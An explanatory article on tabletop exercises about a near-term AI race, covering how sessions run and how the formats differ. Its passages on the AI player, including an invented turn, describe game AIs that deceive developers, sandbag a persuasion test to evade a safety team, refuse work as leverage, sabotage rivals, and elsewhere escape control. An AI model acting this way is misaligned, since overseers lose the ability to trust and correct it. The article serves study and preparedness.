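# Tabletop exercises on a near-term AI race: how they are run, how variants change them, and what participants learn

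## What a tabletop exercise on an AI race is and who runs them

A tabletop exercise on an AI race is a facilitated session in which people play governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves, and decide what each would do as AI improves very quickly. Researchers use these exercises to explore how the arrival of advanced AI might go, and policy organisations use them to prepare officials for it. Most sessions last two to four hours.

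The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance runs a typical example, the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. The game begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. One participant plays the US government, and others play the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each half-hour turn represents one to three months. The facilitator, whom the organisers call "Reality", plays the rest of the world, decides whether contested actions succeed, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. A session lasts three or four hours and covers at most about two years of game time.

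### How it differs from its neighbours

Tabletop exercises come from emergency planning. The EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* describes them as informal meetings in which members of an emergency team talk through their roles and responses, usually with a facilitator. Hospital staff rehearsing for a flood play themselves, but most participants in an AI race exercise play someone else, because the real decision-makers (a president, a few chief executives, the Chinese leadership) seldom take part. The results therefore depend heavily on how well a researcher or a congressional staffer can guess what those people would do.

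In a written scenario, the writers decide what everybody does, and they can go back and change a step that looks implausible. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they scrapped their draft of *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, and started again many times. In an exercise, players make the decisions, so the person playing the company may do something that the person playing China did not foresee and must answer within minutes.

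In a short decision game, players receive one situation, choose a response and discuss it, but they don't play out the consequences. A multi-day wargame has the same parts as a tabletop exercise on a larger scale, with teams in separate rooms, a staff of adjudicators and often detailed rules or computer models. It is so expensive that organisers can seldom repeat it. The formats overlap. In some exercises from RAND, the American policy research organisation, a simulated committee spends two hours on a single crisis, which is close to a decision game.

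### The AI ideas behind the exercises

The central idea in many of these games is that AI will become good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expresses this effect as a multiplier. In the web edition of its scenario *AI 2027*, a multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much research progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier applies only to progress from better algorithms, while larger computers, the other source of progress, arrive at their usual pace.

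Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching skilled humans to far surpassing them. In the scenario it lasts about nine months, from an AI that can do the work of the best human coders (March 2027) to superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task (December 2027). Manuel's repost of the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum includes the arithmetic for the first stretch, from the superhuman coder to an AI that outdoes people at all AI research. Human researchers alone would need a median of about 42 months for this stretch. The authors assume that the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 along the way, which roughly divides that time by ten, to about four months. Both inputs are guesses, and the authors thought progress over 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

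In a slow takeoff, the same change takes longer. Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote the scenario, has argued for deliberately bringing one about. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), he describes a plan under which development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. According to the scenario, this results from training. Developers reward a system for answers that look good, but outside a narrow range of checkable tasks, training cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only appear honest. The system may learn to satisfy its graders while pursuing a different goal, and its developers may not notice. Some exercises therefore have a separate player represent the AIs.

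"Race" refers to the developers' incentives. A company or country that stops to check whether its AI is safe gives up part of its lead, usually measured in months, and a rival that does not stop may overtake it. Each side therefore has a reason to continue even if all would prefer a slower pace. In *AI 2027* the leading company races both China and its American competitors. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow down on their own and who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

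The word "race" also implies that a lead of a few months can turn into a lasting advantage, for instance because a small gap in AI becomes a decisive gap in military power. The governments in *AI 2027* believe this. Someone who doubts it will find much of what players do in these exercises harder to justify, because such a short lead is worth a large risk only if the advantage lasts.

### The AI 2027 scenario

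*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain hands more and more of its research to its own AIs. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027 and stays a few months behind. In the autumn OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned and working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the system. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor to serve its own interests, and that successor wins the trust of the US government. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace treaty that leaves one misaligned AI in charge. In the "slowdown" ending the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Outside researchers join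 the project, catch copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, shut it down and build safer systems whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives, in April 2028, under the control of a small group of executives and officials. Rodriguez and Cox, writing in 2026, sum up the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

Not all the authors expected events to move as fast as the scenario describes. The title names the year they thought most likely, but their median estimates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the writing, and the AI Futures Project's exercise now starts from a moment in the finished text. If a group plays the exercise and reaches an outcome close to one of the published endings, that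 result therefore gives the ending little independent support.

### What a game can be for

A Lawfare article on wargaming lists three main uses: teaching, exploration and analysis. Elizabeth Bartels's RAND dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis* (2020), distinguishes four types of games meant to inform policy. Designers use a system exploration game to draw out what experts already assume about a problem, including who matters in it, what they want and what leads to what. An alternative conditions game is closer to an experiment, in which the designers change one feature of the situation, hold the rest fixed and see whether players decide differently. Players in an innovation game look for new options, and those in an evaluation game try out an existing plan to find where it fails. Teaching games fall outside this scheme because they succeed when the players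 learn something, even if nobody else does.

A design that suits one of these purposes can work badly for another. An innovation game needs players who are free to try anything and a facilitator willing to improvise. That freedom undermines a comparison between runs, because they will then differ in many ways besides the one under study. A teacher will steer a session towards the lesson, but in a system exploration game, steering distorts the result by mixing the facilitator's assumptions with the experts'. Evaluation is probably the hardest purpose for an AI race exercise to serve. Planners rehearsing an evacuation can check their plan against known facts, such as the width of the roads, but nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so whether a plan succeeds in the game depends on the judgement of whoever runs it.

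Organisers often want several of these things at once. *Intelligence Rising*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, lists three functions for the game of the same name, which originated there. The game should make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to policy teams and students, pass on lessons from research on AI governance, and let researchers study how these audiences think about competition over AI. The first aim is in tension with the third, because what players say about AI risk late in a session is weak evidence of their own views if the session was built to make that risk feel real.

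The AI Futures Project's stated use for its exercise is closer to system exploration. Its members report in *About Us* that the exercise has helped them and many participants think about how artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) might go. Girven, who described RAND's series in autumn 2025, gives its goal as "not prediction but preparedness", by which he means working out in advance which decisions, capabilities and playbooks a government would need.

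### From a three-person role-play to RAND's series

Intelligence Rising grew out of a role-play about the future of AI in 2017, which Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, joined with two other people while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The role-play "did not end well", in CSER's words. Avin wanted others to have the experience, so from 2018 he developed it into a game with a seed grant and collaborators from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University.

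The role-play was free-form at first. Players represented a wide range of powerful actors and could attempt anything, each turn covered two years, and an expert facilitator narrated the results. The designers then specified the actors, their resources, the technologies they could develop and the rules for resolving their actions. Sessions became more alike, and facilitators needed less expertise. Later changes simplified the technology and gave players explicit victory conditions, partly to help the team evaluate sessions. In Bartels's terms, the game moved from open exploration towards teaching, and runs became somewhat easier to compare. It now has five versions, including an online game, an educational board game and a free-form role-play for large groups. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity founded in 2022, oversees it.

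AI advances much faster in the AI Futures Project's exercise. A session of Intelligence Rising often covers ten to fourteen years in two-year turns, and the entire takeoff in *AI 2027* would fit inside one of those turns. Part of the difference is probably that people who work on AI changed their expectations between 2018 and 2025. The project has run its exercise more than 30 times, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. According to the project's description, the game starts in April 2027, when the United States has a superhuman coder and China has a stolen copy of it. The Montréal version begins nine months later.

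RAND began publishing results in October 2025, in a series of reports called *Infinite Potential*. By then, Girven reports, his team had run 52 sessions over the previous year using nine crisis scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour session. The first report, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), covers Two Moonshots, a scenario about a direct race. China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and an American company claims to have reached it already and wants help from Washington. Other scenarios in the series have less to do with rivalry. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of Robot Insurgency, in which players form a simulated committee of the National Security Council. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) gathered 119 participants over ten runs of a crisis that begins with the accidental release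 of an AI-generated virus.

### Who runs them at the end of 2026

RAND is the largest organiser. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports "hundreds" of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners on its page for the *"Day After" AGI Games*. RAND's European branch has used the method with other governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members. Technology Strategy Roleplay offers its exercise, Intelligence Rising, to organisations, and past players include AI doctoral students and staff of leading AI laboratories. The AI Futures Project runs its own exercise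 on request and invites others to run it, so local groups like the one in Montréal hold sessions too.

American agencies hold AI tabletop exercises too, though those they have publicised concern cyber defence. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a four-hour exercise with more than 50 experts from government and industry. In April 2026 the Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for the second exercise in its own series, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

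AI companies also rehearse for crises. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for the news site Axios on 9 October that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately gaming out the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They think the most likely catastrophe is a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, but said it does not regard them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

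These sessions deal with the aftermath of a disaster and involve no contest between developers, and Curi does not call them tabletop exercises. Much of the planning concerns Congress. The executives see no chance of regulation passing now, and they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe.

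## How a session of the AI 2027 exercise runs

Players and local organisers have described sessions of the AI Futures Project's exercise in detail, from the invitation to the closing discussion. Groups change the list of roles, the length of a turn and even the starting date, but the stages stay much the same.

### Players and roles

A typical session has about a dozen players. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played in one with a dozen people around a conference table and a facilitator from the team behind *AI 2027*. Larger groups can also play, such as the 18 people who came to the first Munich session.

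The Montréal list of roles is close to the minimum. In Adler's session, different people played the US President and his chief of staff, and one man represented the whole AI safety field. The Munich group's host, Parzival, writes in *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)* that its players can be named people and institutions, including Sam Altman, Xi Jinping, Elon Musk and *The New York Times*. They can also be "o5", an imagined future OpenAI model, or the "decentralized AI agent ecosystem". In a small group, the facilitator may have to decide how Europe, Taiwan and the rival American companies react.

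Organisers match people to roles in different ways. The players in Adler's session drew on experience in fields such as AI and national security. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw in September 2025. According to its *AGI Animals Wargame*, it invited people who could influence the movement's direction and assigned roles by expertise. In Munich, anyone interested could come and choose a role. An enthusiast who chooses to play the president has to rely mostly on news coverage, without a former official's memory of how a White House makes decisions.

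### Playing an actor realistically

The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance asks that each participant "acts as that actor realistically would, given its knowledge and incentives". Participants are trying to build the most plausible future they can, so nobody wins by securing the best result for their side. For example, the person playing the chief executive may personally think the company should stop training new models, but should carry on if a real chief executive, with investors to satisfy and a rival a few months behind, would do so.

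The Montréal organisers recommend reading *AI 2027* beforehand, and Parzival asks for at least ten minutes on its website at home, followed by a recap on the day. The reading saves time, because players who don't know what a superhuman coder is would spend the first turns finding out. But everyone who reads to the end also learns that the company's AI deceives its developers, and a character's ignorance is harder to imitate than his incentives. Whoever plays the president, for example, has to respond to a reassuring safety report as a busy politician would, despite knowing what such a report concealed in the story.

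Players may also want the game to end well, which can conflict with the instruction to pursue their character's own goals. Adler describes a shared hope that the group's choices would lead to a peaceful ending. A player trying to save the world will probably play the president as more cautious than the real one. The facilitator can ask "would he really do that?", but somebody still has to judge the answer. Preparation affects realism too. One player in the Sentient Futures game thought the animal organisations had been "woefully underprepared", since probably nobody had worked out a strategy for them in advance.

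### The opening briefing

Before the first turn, all players need to know the date, what the best AI can do, who has it and how far behind the others are. In the original version, set in April 2027, they learn that China has stolen the weights of the American superhuman coder and that research is speeding up on both sides. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

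The AI Futures Project, as quoted by Parzival, starts the exercise in April 2027 because that is the last moment in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The project thought major governments were unlikely to intervene before someone had automated the work of a research engineer, and that companies were unlikely to have security good enough to keep China out any time soon. From then on, it expected governments to consider extreme moves, but it was much less confident about which ones.

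The Montréal session opens in January 2028 rather than April 2027, probably because the earlier date was no longer far enough in the future. Its starting AI is slightly worse at coding than the original, but it matches human experts in a widening range of other work. This gives the government and press players something to react to from the first turn, because an AI that can replace many kinds of office workers affects far more people than one that mainly writes code.

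Both starting points come late in the scenario. In the April 2027 version, superintelligence is due about nine months after the start. It will normally arrive before a player can build a chip factory or get a treaty through several parliaments.

### Turns and rulings

Turns usually last half an hour, as in Montréal, but sessions vary in length, and at least one took more than six hours. If the briefing and closing discussion together take an hour of a four-hour session, there is time for six turns. Each turn covers one to three months, so the session simulates six to eighteen months. A facilitator can make each turn cover more time while little is happening and less when AI is improving quickly.

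In Munich, each turn lasts ten minutes and covers one month. Game time passes at the same rate as in the longest Montréal turns, which cover three months in half an hour. The shorter turns let players respond to one another three times as often, but leave less time to negotiate within each turn. Ten minutes is very little time for two governments to agree on how to inspect each other's data centres.

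AI abilities rise from turn to turn at the pace set by the *AI 2027* forecast, unless something in the game interferes. During a turn, players talk, bargain and announce what they will do. Many actions need no ruling, such as the chief executive moving staff to the safety team when nobody objects. The facilitator can refuse actions that are beyond the actor's power, such as a newspaper ordering an air strike. The remaining actions are contested, either because another player opposes them or because their success is in doubt. Examples include a theft, a blockade, and an attempt to shut down an AI that resists.

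To decide whether an action succeeds, the facilitator considers who is acting, with what resources and against what defences. If one result seems clearly more plausible, the facilitator declares it. Otherwise the facilitator estimates the probability of success, and the result depends on a die roll. An action with a 30 per cent chance succeeds on a 1, 2 or 3 on a ten-sided die. The roll prevents the facilitator from choosing the result, but the facilitator still sets the odds, and one who thinks Chinese spies are very capable will give Chinese spying a higher chance of success than one who does not.

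The game master also has little time to judge players' moves. A dozen people may each try something inventive in the same half hour, and one participant wished that the simulation could respond accurately to people's strategies instead of depending on quick calls by an overstretched game master. The problem is probably worst in sessions with a strong technical or military element, since few facilitators know enough about chip production, cyber defence and the Chinese leadership to rule on all of them at once.

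### The AI player

The person playing the AI begins by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The possible results include aligned goals (those the developers intended), misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. The roll reflects uncertainty about how real systems will behave. The AI Futures Project and Adler both assume that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first very capable ones could have human values or quite different ones.

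Play is least predictable when the AI has mixed motives. Adler's AI was not evil, but it was to put its own survival first whenever that conflicted with doing right by humanity. In another session, the AI followed its developers' written rules but also had a short-sighted urge to score well on its current task. In a third, it wanted power, but within ethical limits.

Written rules can become part of the contest. One group used OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave, as the rules for an AI that wanted to obey them. The AI put broad principles such as human rights first and obedience to its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before anyone else talks to it, second. When a struggle for control broke out inside the company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt.

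The other players do not learn the result of the opening roll. They have to infer the AI's goals from its actions and from whatever tests the safety team thinks to run, and they can mistake a misaligned AI for an aligned one or the reverse. In the session with the power-seeking AI, the American companies' safety tests found nothing because they mainly looked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not have committed. In a different session, the Western AI was aligned, but it announced that it was holding back each time its developers tried to draw out its full abilities. The other players were horrified and took it to be misaligned. The AI's player explained after the game that the AI had been slowing things down to make the transition smoother.

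An AI player can also refuse some work, rather than simply obey or rebel. In one exercise, the misaligned AIs refused to build more capable successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them, the same worry humans have about AI. In another, the American AI stopped improving itself until the company put people the AI trusted in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage the Chinese project meanwhile. Refusal works as a threat because, by this stage, the company depends on the AI for its research.

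The AI becomes more capable each round, including at training better AIs, but the person playing it does not. Adler assumed that all his plans were worse than a real superintelligence's would be. Whether a person can stand in for a superintelligence at all affects how much the results are worth as evidence. A facilitator can partly make up for the player's limits by letting the player state an aim and then ruling on the result. For example, the player need not persuade the chief of staff if the AI is so persuasive that the attempt would very likely work. Some abilities may matter before they become superhuman. In one session, the AIs could gain decisive influence when they were very good at persuasion but not yet better than every human.

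One person also has to represent an enormous number of AIs, because a trained model can run as many copies at once as the available chips allow. The game therefore treats shares of the world's computing power as shares of the AI population. In one session, the copies in OpenAI's data centres made up about 20 per cent of all AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one later point. The five largest groups held roughly 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people, so it was reasonable as a first approximation to play between one and four AI factions and treat the rest as minor actors who could cause trouble or give warnings.

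Some people dispute this simplification because a model's goals may come largely from its instructions, in which case a million copies with different prompts would be closer to a million separate actors than to one. The defence is that copies working for a single company have nearly the same prompt, because the company wants them to cooperate. This is convincing for copies that do a company's internal research, but less so for copies it rents out to the public. The session with the OpenAI figures was designed to cover both situations. The best model stayed private during one phase, which left one AI with nearly half the world's computing power far ahead of the rest, and was open to the public in another. The public's AIs did not change the outcome much.

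Counting computing power also shows players what an attack on it would do. In the same session, missile strikes destroyed many data centres. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, at once became more important, because the same monthly output was now a larger fraction of what remained. If Taiwan adds 3 per cent to the world's stock each month and half the stock is destroyed, it adds 6 per cent of the remainder. (These two percentages are illustrative.)

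### An invented turn

The following turn, including its numbers and rulings, is made up. It assumes that players may pass private notes to the facilitator.

The second turn of a game that began in January 2028 covers March and April. The leading American company is five months ahead of China. Its AI lets it improve its algorithms four times as fast as human researchers could alone, so in these two months it will make progress that would take them eight. The opening roll gave the AI mixed goals, which are to follow its developers' rules and to gain influence. Only the AI's player and the facilitator know this.

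Two players hand in notes. One writes that China will bribe an engineer to copy the weights of the company's newest model. The other writes that the AI will deliberately do badly on the safety team's test of how persuasive it is, so that executives keep taking its advice.

Meanwhile, the president and the chief executive negotiate. The company wants priority access to new chips. The president wants officials on site, a say in when models go on sale, and better security. After 15 minutes, they agree that the company will get its chips, admit the officials, keep the new model private until May, and run background checks on its staff from April.

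The facilitator decides the outcome of the AI's action without rolling dice. The safety team has said it is looking for sabotage and escape attempts. Nobody is checking whether the AI is holding back, so the deception works.

The facilitator starts with a 50 per cent chance that the theft succeeds, then lowers it to 40 because the company restricted access to its models last turn. A roll of 1 to 4 on a ten-sided die will mean success. The die shows 3, so China gets the model.

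The facilitator has ruled that the bribe took place in March, before the background checks began. The checks would have lowered the chance of success to 20 per cent, and a 3 would have meant failure. Another facilitator could reasonably have dated the bribe after the checks began, which would have changed the rest of the game.

| State of the world (invented) | Start of March | End of April |
|---|---|---|
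| Company's lead over China | 5 months | 1 month |
| Speed of the company's algorithmic research, compared with humans alone | 4 times | 6 times |
| Leading company's share of AI computing power | 20% | 30% |
| Other American companies' share | 35% | 30% |
| China's share | 15% | 15% |
| Everyone else's share | 30% | 25% |

China remains a month behind because it needs time to get the stolen model working and has only half as much computing power as the company. The AI player now speaks for both the company's copies of the model, which have 30 per cent of the world's computing power, and China's copies, which have up to 15 per cent and Chinese instructions.

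The facilitator publicly announces only that the company has more chips and a better model. The president still believes the United States has a five-month lead. The safety team reports that the AI is not especially persuasive. If China proposes a joint pause in May, the president may well turn it down to protect a lead that no longer exists.

### Ending and debrief

Most runs continue until someone develops superintelligence, according to the project's description. A game can also end because time runs out, and the facilitator may then have to say how the remaining conflicts would probably have turned out.

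The players then step out of their roles and compare what they knew. The AI's player can reveal its goals, and the others can find out about thefts and deals they missed. Without this discussion, the players in the run with the secretly aligned AI would have left with the wrong explanation of the whole game. Sentient Futures also asked its participants what had felt realistic, what had broken down and what the organisers should improve. Some participants publish lessons afterwards, as Adler did. At least one session has used the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was there, so a published account may leave out who played which role.

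### Materials and the online version

The AI Futures Project is still working on the exercise. It lists tabletop exercises among the duties of its managing director, Lauren Mangla, on its team page, and says on its donation page that it is developing them for decision-makers. It also plays versions with other assumptions about governments, such as "Plan A" and "Optimal China".

The exercise's mechanics have been harder to find than its scenario. When the project advertised for a developer in 2025, one volunteer asked whether a write-up of the exercise existed and complained that the *AI 2027* summary contained "precious little mechanical information". Sentient Futures learned how the exercise worked by playing it once unchanged before writing its own scenario. The AI Futures Project gave it early guidance, and it tried the new scenario at a conference before the Warsaw session.

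One version of the exercise, which focuses on animals, runs for four rounds in three hours and begins in January 2029. The players represent governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media. After the second round, players heard that American laboratories had built AGI. The organisers have published their materials and instructions so that other groups can run the game. The one change they would make is to force players to spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race.

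In 2025 the project was looking for a developer to build an online edition of the exercise. *Help the AI 2027 Team Make an Online AGI Wargame* describes the planned game. A person would play through an AI takeoff while large language models, the technology behind chatbots, played the other characters, so the game would need no human facilitator. The project hoped that millions of people would eventually play it, and expected it to look and feel very different from an in-person session while conveying similar content.

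Each group of a dozen needs several hours of a knowledgeable facilitator's time. This is the main limit on the exercise, and software would remove it. A language model would then have to make judgements such as whether a theft succeeds or a president gives way, and a mistaken assumption about either could recur in every game instead of varying from one facilitator to the next. One commenter urged the project to design for any mixture of people and language models from the start, because adding more human players later would be difficult. Such a design would preserve some of the bargaining between people that a single-player game loses. In late 2026, neither the project's team page nor its donation page mentioned an online game.

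## Design choices and what each one settles in advance

In the AI 2027 exercise, players decide most of what happens, but the organisers fix the speed of AI progress in advance. Every exercise has parts that players cannot change, which are easy to mistake for findings. Ten groups in a row ending up in a race means little if the opening briefing already put them in one. Two other formats fix different things. Intelligence Rising has many more rules than the AI 2027 exercise, and in RAND's Day After exercises the researchers write the main events beforehand.

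### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Four teams play. The introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list them as two states, the United States and China, and two technology companies, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent (a Chinese internet company). Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence over opinion, talent and law), cyber power and budget, as well as a stock of "AI talent", meaning researchers.

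*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which each turn takes about half an hour and represents two years. After negotiating, every team commits to two policy actions and an allocation of its researchers, without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the choices at once. Policy actions are open-ended, and a team might hack a rival, push for a law, or spend budget to raise one of its powers. A game lasts four to six turns, so each team gets only eight to twelve policy actions.

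Research follows a technology tree, a chart in which each advance unlocks later ones and can also unlock products and capabilities that change a team's scores. In the slides' example, a general language model adds one to talent. It also unlocks a text-completion product, which adds one to the budget, and automated propaganda, which adds one to soft power.

All four teams share a score for global stability. In an earlier version of their study, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) say it starts at 7 out of 10. Elections come every two turns (four years of game time).

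### RAND's Day After format

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Day After exercise is run. It lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US President on security. The facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. Role-play is light. For example, whoever plays the Treasury Secretary represents the Treasury's interests, but need not stick to them or imitate a real secretary.

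An expert briefs the committee on an unfolding crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss courses of action their fictional staffs have prepared and agree on a recommendation for the President. In the second turn, the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. At the end, the facilitator asks them to judge their first response given what they now know. Some runs finish with backcasting, in which players work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented or softened it.

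In Robot Insurgency, the first briefing reports a cyberattack through vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in game time, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

The format of RAND's exercises reflects its researchers' view that US policy on AGI will probably develop more through crises and incidents than through planning in advance. The exercises therefore start after something has gone wrong. A designer who expected Congress to act early would start the game at a different point.

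### Free or scripted events

A scripted exercise presents the same crisis to every group. In the second briefing of Robot Insurgency, players learn that AI agents are to blame, whatever they recommended a week earlier, so they can see whether their first response still looks sensible once they know the culprit. A group that prepared to confront China in the first turn may now need China's help. But players can't learn whether a better response would have contained the agents, because the script doesn't allow any response to contain them.

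Two Moonshots is the Day After scenario closest to an AI race. Its script has the race already under way when play begins and makes an American company the first to claim success, in the second turn. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players still argued about many questions, including whether the technical claims were true, whether being first brings a lasting advantage, and how long the government had to act. The committee can recommend speeding up or seeking an understanding with China, but players can't learn whether China would accept one because nobody plays China.

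In Intelligence Rising, most events result from the teams' actions, although the designers also built in random ones. A session can produce a war or a treaty that nobody planned, but unscripted events make runs hard to compare. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox report in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020) that their early, unstructured games covered so many different scenarios that patterns were difficult to identify.

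A script helps organisers compare groups only if they keep it unchanged and the groups are alike. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between its four runs to sharpen the discussion. The groups also differed. One consisted of 11 current or former officials, and another of 11 analysts and one official. If those two groups made different recommendations, their backgrounds or the changes to the script could explain the difference.

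### Who gets a seat

In the free-form games that preceded Intelligence Rising, players could take almost any role, including health ministries, weapons makers, advocacy groups and the United Nations. The designers limited the structured game to two governments and two companies because they wanted to study relations between the leading AI powers and between states and their corporate champions. The 2020 version had eight players, two in each organisation. Each government had a president and a defence minister, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. This allowed for disagreements within a government or company, which can't happen when one person plays the whole organisation.

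The facilitator decides what happens with any actor that no participant plays. In one online session, the four teams agreed on a treaty to stop most work on more capable AI, then learned that companies nobody was playing had continued that work. The facilitator's assumption about those companies weakened the treaty as much as any player's actions did.

Organisers may remove a role because its player has nothing to do. A similar AI game tested in Berkeley originally included the European Union but dropped it for this reason. Europe might have little influence over advanced AI, or the game might just have offered few of the actions Europe is good at, such as regulating a large market. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on powerful actors and left out people in marginalised positions. *AGI development role playing game*, a home-made game based on Intelligence Rising, adds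 a team for the AI alignment community, the people who work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. This team gets as many actions as the Chinese government, which overstates the influence of safety advocates.

The three formats differ most in how they represent the AI. In the AI 2027 exercise, a human opponent plays the AI and can deceive the others, a role Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Intelligence Rising has no AI team. The danger comes from building a transformative technology without enough safety measures, so teams can reduce it through research. In Robot Insurgency, RAND scripted the AI with unknown motives and had it ignore all attempts at communication, so no group could negotiate with it.

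### Fixed or open technology paths

A technology tree lets players experience trade-offs between profitable products and long-term research, and between racing for AGI and working on safety. It also shows players that AGI is possible and roughly which steps lead there. Real developers have no such chart, and real governments can't look up how many steps a rival has left. Because players can see the end of the tree, they may coordinate more easily or panic sooner than their real counterparts would.

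The cards contain smaller assumptions. If automated propaganda always adds a point of soft power, the designer has assumed that it works. A designer who thought it changed few minds would have written a different card, and teams would have had less reason to build automated propaganda.

Avin and colleagues openly state their largest assumption, that AI advances quickly. They could not stage a realistic role-play in the politics of 2050 or 2100, so they moved dramatic changes into a period whose politics players could imagine. They also wanted a more engaging game and thought decision-makers most needed to prepare for AI transforming society within decades. A session can therefore show how people might behave if AI advances quickly, but not whether it will.

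RAND sets its exercises 12 to 18 months ahead, and players assume that technology and world politics have barely changed except where the script mentions a change. This spares busy officials from learning about an imaginary world. It also leaves out gradual developments that might come before such a crisis, such as new laws or several smaller accidents from which governments had already learned.

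An open path avoids some of these problems by letting players propose any technology, but the facilitator then has to decide what each one can do. Even with the tree, some players of Intelligence Rising invented products that were not on it.

### Limits on actions

Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the limit of two policy actions per turn creates an "attention economy". A real government does thousands of things in two years, but a president can personally push only a few of them. A team that uses one action on a treaty and the other on recruiting researchers has none left for a crisis over Taiwan, so players learn which problems they are willing to neglect.

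The limit also lets Tencent take as many actions as the United States, though it may have less power to put behind each one. Because the teams choose at the same time, nobody can answer a rival's move until the next turn, two years later. This makes surprise attacks and broken promises more rewarding than they would be if a government could respond within days. The AI 2027 exercise has shorter turns, so the delay is much smaller.

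Avin and colleagues used a looser guideline for their free-form games. About one action in ten should be one the player thinks the real actor has a 10 per cent chance of taking. Players who follow it will sometimes surprise one another, but won't make drastic moves at every meeting.

In a Day After exercise, players can only make recommendations. They may ask their staffs for other options, but most groups will probably spend much of a two-hour meeting on the ones RAND prepared.

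### Secrecy

At least one of a team's two policy actions in Intelligence Rising must be public. Teams can keep the other secret and use it to spy, sabotage or break an agreement, so rivals have to guess what they did. The home-made version is more open, with up to two public actions and one private action per group. Neither ratio is based on evidence about how much governments hide. Research can be secret too, so players must decide whether to publish an advance or conceal it, and how to respond when they suspect a rival of concealing one.

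Players need to understand the secrecy rules for this to work. In the online session with the failed treaty, the person playing Alphabet wanted to pursue AGI in secret but did the research openly because they were unsure how secret moves worked. China responded with a military attack. The game might have ended differently if the rule had been clearer.

RAND's players all sit in one meeting and hear the same briefings. They are uncertain about the outside world, such as who attacked or whether a company's claim is true, but have no hidden plans against one another. The format is useful for studying how a committee handles poor intelligence, but not for finding out whether a treaty would survive cheating.

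### The dispute over victory conditions

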